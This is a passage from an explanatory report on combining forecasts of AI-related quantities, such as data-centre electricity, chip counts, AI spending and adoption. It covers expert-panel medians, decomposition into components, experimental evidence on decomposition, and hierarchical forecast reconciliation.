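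Group medians differ much less than individual forecasts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert forecast 92 GW of hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 MW) worldwide in 2030, the median superforecaster 86 GW and the median member of the public 83 GW. All three are within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 GW, but this is weak evidence that either the panel or the IEA is right, because the panel used the IEA's definition and its estimate for 2024.

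Forecasters can interpret a question differently even when its wording is fixed. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Another question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the panel's organisers reported the average answers as probabilities. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread the question. For example, someone who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and thinks every panellist would recognise it, expects the share answering "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%. The mean of that forecast is 30%, but its median is 0%. The organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect their main findings.

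Changing a question's wording can have a larger effect than any of these misreadings. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-examines the survey and recommends combining its questions about tasks and occupations.

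A panel can also assign probabilities to scenarios, so that the forecasts made under them can be combined. In the 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert forecast that reported US losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The experts' average probabilities in 2025 were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. If losses under moderate progress are halfway between the other two, at $58 billion, the probability-weighted forecast is 0.28 × 46 + 0.49 × 58 + 0.23 × 70, or about $57 billion. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as means and uses probabilities from the question that titotal criticised.

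No method of combining the panel's answers would remove the errors its members share. For instance, everyone who forecast assisted work hours saw a baseline of 2%, which Murphy and colleagues later replaced with 4.1%. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though on a set that apparently had only 15 problems. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts, including Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too.

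Shared evidence is also a reason not to extremise the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. These are seven famous problems in mathematics. Extremising with a = 2 would have cut the forecast to about 1%. But many forecasters relied on the same public evidence, such as AI's results in mathematics competitions and the fact that people had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years to 2025. There was therefore little reason for the group to be that much more confident than its members.

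## When is it better to combine the components than the totals?

An analyst can also combine forecasts one component at a time. The method starts from an identity, a formula for the target quantity that is true by definition. The analyst collects each forecaster's value for every component, combines the values for each component separately, and puts the results back into the formula. For the electricity that AI chips use in a year, the identity is

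electricity = chips in service × rated power per chip × utilisation × facility overhead × hours.

Utilisation here means the average power a chip draws as a share of its rating. Facility overhead is the PUE.

### Two totals that agree by accident

In this invented example, forecasters A and B agree on everything except the number of chips and the power of each one.

| | Chips (millions) | Power per chip (kW) | Total power (GW) |
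|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |
| B | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Average of the totals | | | 22.5 |
| Average of each component, multiplied | 25 | 0.95 | 23.75 |

At 60% utilisation and an overhead of 1.2, the two averages come to 142 and 150 TWh a year.

Averaging the totals assumes that each forecaster's component estimates should be kept together. That might be right if factories can make either many small chips or fewer large ones, because a forecaster who expects larger chips should then expect fewer of them. IDC, for example, cut its forecast of chip numbers because buyers were choosing more powerful models.

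Averaging the components assumes that A's chip count could just as well go with B's power per chip. This gives four possible totals: 21, 24, 14 (20 million chips at 0.7 kW) and 36 GW (30 million at 1.2 kW). Their mean is 23.75 GW. Averaging the components gives a higher answer than averaging the totals here only because the forecaster who expects more chips also expects less power per chip. If A had expected both more chips and more power per chip, averaging the components would have given the lower answer.

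A expects 50% more chips than B, but B expects each chip to need 71% more power, so their totals differ by only 14%. If A is right about the chips and B about the power, the total will be 36 GW, and both forecasts will have been at least a third too low. Comparing the components also shows what to check, such as whether A and B define a chip differently, or whether one counts old chips that the other assumes operators have retired.

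With geometric means, combining the components always gives the same answer as combining the totals, provided that every forecaster supplies every component and has the same weight throughout. The geometric means here are 24.5 million chips and 0.917 kW, which multiply to 22.4 GW, and the geometric mean of the totals, 21 and 24 GW, is also 22.4 GW. Splitting up a forecast therefore adds no information by itself. It helps when the analyst can treat the components differently, for example by replacing a guess with a measurement or by trusting different forecasters on different components.

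Suppose A's typical error is 10% for the number of chips and 30% for the power per chip, B's are the reverse, and all the errors are independent. Each total then has a typical error of about 32%, and the average of the totals has one of about 22%. Combining A's chip count with B's power per chip reduces the typical error to about 14%. With the numbers in the table, this gives a forecast of 36 GW, far above either forecaster's total. Before publishing such a figure, an analyst should be very sure that A and B are counting the same chips.

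### When a rebuilt total is more accurate

Measured in logarithms, the error of a product is the sum of its components' errors, so its variance is

variance of the total = sum of the components' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs.

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by the typical size of each. It is positive when the errors tend to go in the same direction. A total rebuilt from its components is therefore more accurate than a direct forecast when the components are known well enough and their errors do not reinforce one another.

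As an invented example, suppose the typical errors, in logarithms, are 0.20 (roughly 20%) for the number of chips, 0.15 for power per chip, 0.25 for utilisation and 0.05 for overhead. The hours in a year are known exactly, so they add no error. Suppose also that a direct forecast of the total has a typical error of 0.40.

| How the component errors are related | Typical error of the rebuilt total |
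|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 0.46 |
| Correlation of −0.8 between chips and power, others independent | 0.28 |

If the errors in every pair of components have the same correlation, the rebuilt total loses its advantage once that correlation passes 0.11. It is hard to stay below that limit in a boom, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about AI will probably overestimate both the number of chips and how heavily operators use them. A shortage lowers the correlation, because operators with fewer chips than they want will use them more heavily.

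The same rule applies to a sum, but without logarithms. For example, Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centres in 2023 used 125–200 TWh of electricity in North America, 105–180 in Asia Pacific, 55–80 in Europe and 5–10 in the rest of the world. Their world range, 290–470 TWh, runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. That is right only if all four estimates are too high or too low together. If the regional errors were independent, the range would be about 109 TWh wide instead of 180. The best width is probably between the two, because regional studies share some of their data.

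### Experiments with people

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested decomposition mostly by asking people to estimate facts the researchers could look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked for quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in a year. They found that people did better when supplying the components and leaving the arithmetic to a computer.

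MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helped only with very large numbers that people know little about. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities either directly or by combining estimates of their components. In the table, an error ratio of 2 means estimates were typically twice or half the correct answer.

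| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, by components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
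| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat, world, per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and made them worse for three of the four small ones. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant (area, accidents and wheat). Among the small numbers, the estimates for the coin improved significantly, while those for Argentine immigrants became significantly worse.

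MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large numbers as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but this figure is the median difference between the error ratios. The median error ratio for the six large numbers fell from 27 to 8.5, about a threefold improvement. For the small numbers, it rose from 3.4 to 10.5.

The immigration question shows how decomposition fails. The median estimate of one component, the US population, was wrong by a factor of nearly two, though a working forecaster would have looked that figure up. The participants also disagreed about each component as much as about the answer, so splitting the question gave them several hard questions instead of one.

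MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies. Decomposition reduced the error for all nine problems with very large and uncertain answers, and had no overall effect on the error for six others. In the 1975 study, it reduced the median error ratio for the three problems with large, uncertain answers from 18 to 5.7.

MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the total. It also warns that multiplying components makes an estimate especially sensitive to correlated errors. According to Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, the review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that decomposition reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. These are probably the same 15 large-number problems, three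 from 1975, six from a 1988 study and six from 1994. If so, the 42% figure is a more careful summary of the old evidence and adds no new evidence.

Tests on real time series also favour splitting in the right conditions. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series into parts that forces push in different directions. Road deaths, for example, equal miles driven, which tend to rise, multiplied by deaths per mile, which tend to fall. In 800 forecasts of 12 annual series, splitting more than halved the error for the nine series that fully or partly met the conditions, and made little difference to the other three.

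These successes may give too favourable an impression, because few researchers have tested decomposition against a control group. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found only a few such tests. The review noted that many proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith". It also explained that decomposition can reduce accuracy, because the components may be less familiar than the total and answering many questions tires people.

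Decomposition also does little to reduce overconfidence. In the 1994 experiment, people who estimated directly gave themselves, on average, a 39% chance of being within 10% of the answer, and 11% of them were. When people estimated from components, they gave themselves a 33% chance, and 9% were within that range. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports two experiments in which programming students estimated how long projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' distributions, whether or not they had split the project into subtasks. Asking them for generous upper and lower limits helped much more.

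AI electricity use in 2030 is large and uncertain, as the method requires, but only some of its components are easier to forecast than the total. Engineers can measure how much power existing chips use, but forecasters still have to guess how busy operators keep their inference servers.

### Making the parts agree with the total

Some forecasters predict the parts of a quantity and others predict the total, and the predicted parts rarely add up to the predicted total. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast Reconciliation*, call a set of forecasts coherent when they add up as the real quantities must. An analyst can make forecasts coherent by adding up the parts (bottom-up) or dividing up the total (top-down), but the first method wastes the forecast of the total and the second wastes the forecasts of the parts.

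Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, proposed forecasting every part and every total independently, then adjusting all of them by regression until they add up. In an invented example, forecasters expect data centres to use 600 TWh in the United States, 500 TWh elsewhere and 1,000 TWh worldwide. The parts exceed the total by 100. In the simplest version, the analyst makes the smallest adjustments that close the gap, measured by the sum of their squares. Each forecast then moves by a third of the gap:

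567 + 467 = 1,033 (with rounding).

If the forecasts differ in accuracy, the less accurate ones should move further. Suppose their errors are independent, with typical sizes of 40 TWh for the United States, 60 for elsewhere and 120 for the world. Each forecast moves by a share of the gap equal to its error variance divided by the sum of the three variances. The US forecast falls by 8 to 592 TWh, the forecast for elsewhere falls by 18 to 482, and the world forecast rises by 73 to 1,073.

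This is the Bates–Granger method in another form. The forecasts contain two estimates of US electricity use: 600 directly, and 1,000 − 500 = 500 by subtraction. The direct estimate has a variance of 40² = 1,600, and the indirect one 120² + 60² = 18,000. The best weight on the direct estimate is therefore 92%, which gives a weighted average of 592, the same as before. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this equivalence holds in general for minimum trace reconciliation, a widely used method that minimizes the sum of the error variances across all the series.

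So reconciliation also has the weaknesses of estimated weights. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) points out that error variances and covariances are hard to estimate for complicated hierarchies and long horizons, and that minimum trace reconciliation improves forecasts on average but can make a particular set of them worse.

The simplest version has a stronger guarantee. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) cites a proof by Panagiotelis and colleagues that the adjusted set of forecasts is never further from the outcome than the original set. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so an individual forecast can still get worse. If the outcomes in the invented example are 650, 550 and 1,200, the adjustment reduces the sum of squared errors from 45,000 to 41,667 but increases the US forecast's error from 50 to 83.

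Forecasts need extra work when their components multiply. Taking logarithms turns chips × power into a sum, but the number of chips may itself be a sum of Nvidia's chips and custom ones, which is not linear in logarithms. The 2025 paper develops a way to adjust forecasts to satisfy sum and product constraints at once. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) extends this from single numbers to probability distributions and tests it on Swiss population and Australian tourism ratios.

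### Which components forecasters publish

| Quantity | Identity | Published | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market spending | Sum over product categories | Gartner's categories, IDC's servers and storage | Numbers sold and prices |
| Capital spending | Sum over companies | Company guidance and analysts' estimates | The amount spent on AI, 2027 guidance |
| Data centre electricity | Sum over regions, or chips × power × utilisation × overhead × hours | All the steps in LBNL's US model | Measured utilisation |
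| Computing capacity | Chips × computing power per chip | Specifications of existing chips, some shipment estimates | Future designs, retirements |
| Adoption | Sum over size classes of share of firms × adoption rate | Both, from the Census Bureau | Use by staff inside each firm |

Combining components is better when one forecast of market spending covers only part of the total. Gartner's November forecast puts AI infrastructure spending in 2026 at $1.56 trillion, including $528 billion for servers. IDC's July forecast covers only servers and storage, and implies about $485 billion for servers if storage kept its first-quarter share. Averaging the two server figures and keeping Gartner's figures for everything else gives $1.54 trillion, about 1% below Gartner's total. Averaging the two totals would cut Gartner's total by a third. Combining components doesn't correct for the four months between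 the forecasts, so IDC's next release should replace the July figure.

Analysts' consensus forecasts of capital spending already add up forecasts for individual companies. This makes it easy to add or drop a company but improves accuracy only a little. If five companies of equal size have forecast errors with a correlation of 0.6, the typical percentage error of their total is only 18% smaller than that of one company. Splitting spending into the number of chips and their price would be more informative, since forecasters have raised their dollar figures because they expect both more chips and higher prices.

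Combining forecasts by region works well for electricity. LBNL gives no world total, so averaging world totals would leave out its forecast. Averaging its US forecast for 2030 (649 TWh) with the IEA's from early 2025 (430 TWh) and adding the IEA's 515 TWh for other countries gives about 1,055 TWh. The IEA's world total of 945 TWh is the sum of its own regional figures, so it would be a mistake to reconcile LBNL's figure with the IEA's 515 and 945 as if all three were independent forecasts.

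The answer also depends on why LBNL's figure is higher. If the world will make more chips than the IEA assumed, the IEA's forecast for other countries is probably too low as well. If the United States will instead get a larger share of the same number of chips, other countries will use less than 515 TWh, and the world total should hardly change.

Combining the finer components of electricity use requires as much care with definitions as combining totals. For example, London Economics' and LBNL's figures for power per chip measure different things, so they can't be averaged.

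A similar error can occur with computing capacity. IDC counts future high-end chips as multiples of Nvidia's B300, so a chip with four times the B300's computing power would appear in its forecast as four chips. Multiplying that count by the new chip's own computing power would give 16 B300s' worth instead of 4. When the definitions match, combining components works better for computing capacity than for most quantities, because manufacturers publish the computing power of current chips and only the number in service is seriously uncertain. This advantage shrinks in longer-range forecasts, where more of the total comes from chips that nobody has designed yet.

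For adoption, decomposition offers less gain in accuracy, because adoption rates are familiar two-digit percentages, unlike the huge numbers for which it worked in the experiments. Components can still explain a disagreement, such as the gap between 9% and 30% in the expert panel's forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The panel forecast only this total, which is the share of workers who use AI multiplied by the share of their hours in which they use it (if users and non-users work equal hours). An expert could reach 9% by expecting 60% of workers to use AI for 15% of their time, and 30% by expecting 75% to use it for 40%. In this invented example, the experts nearly agree on how many people will use AI, and almost the whole gap comes from how much each of them will use it.
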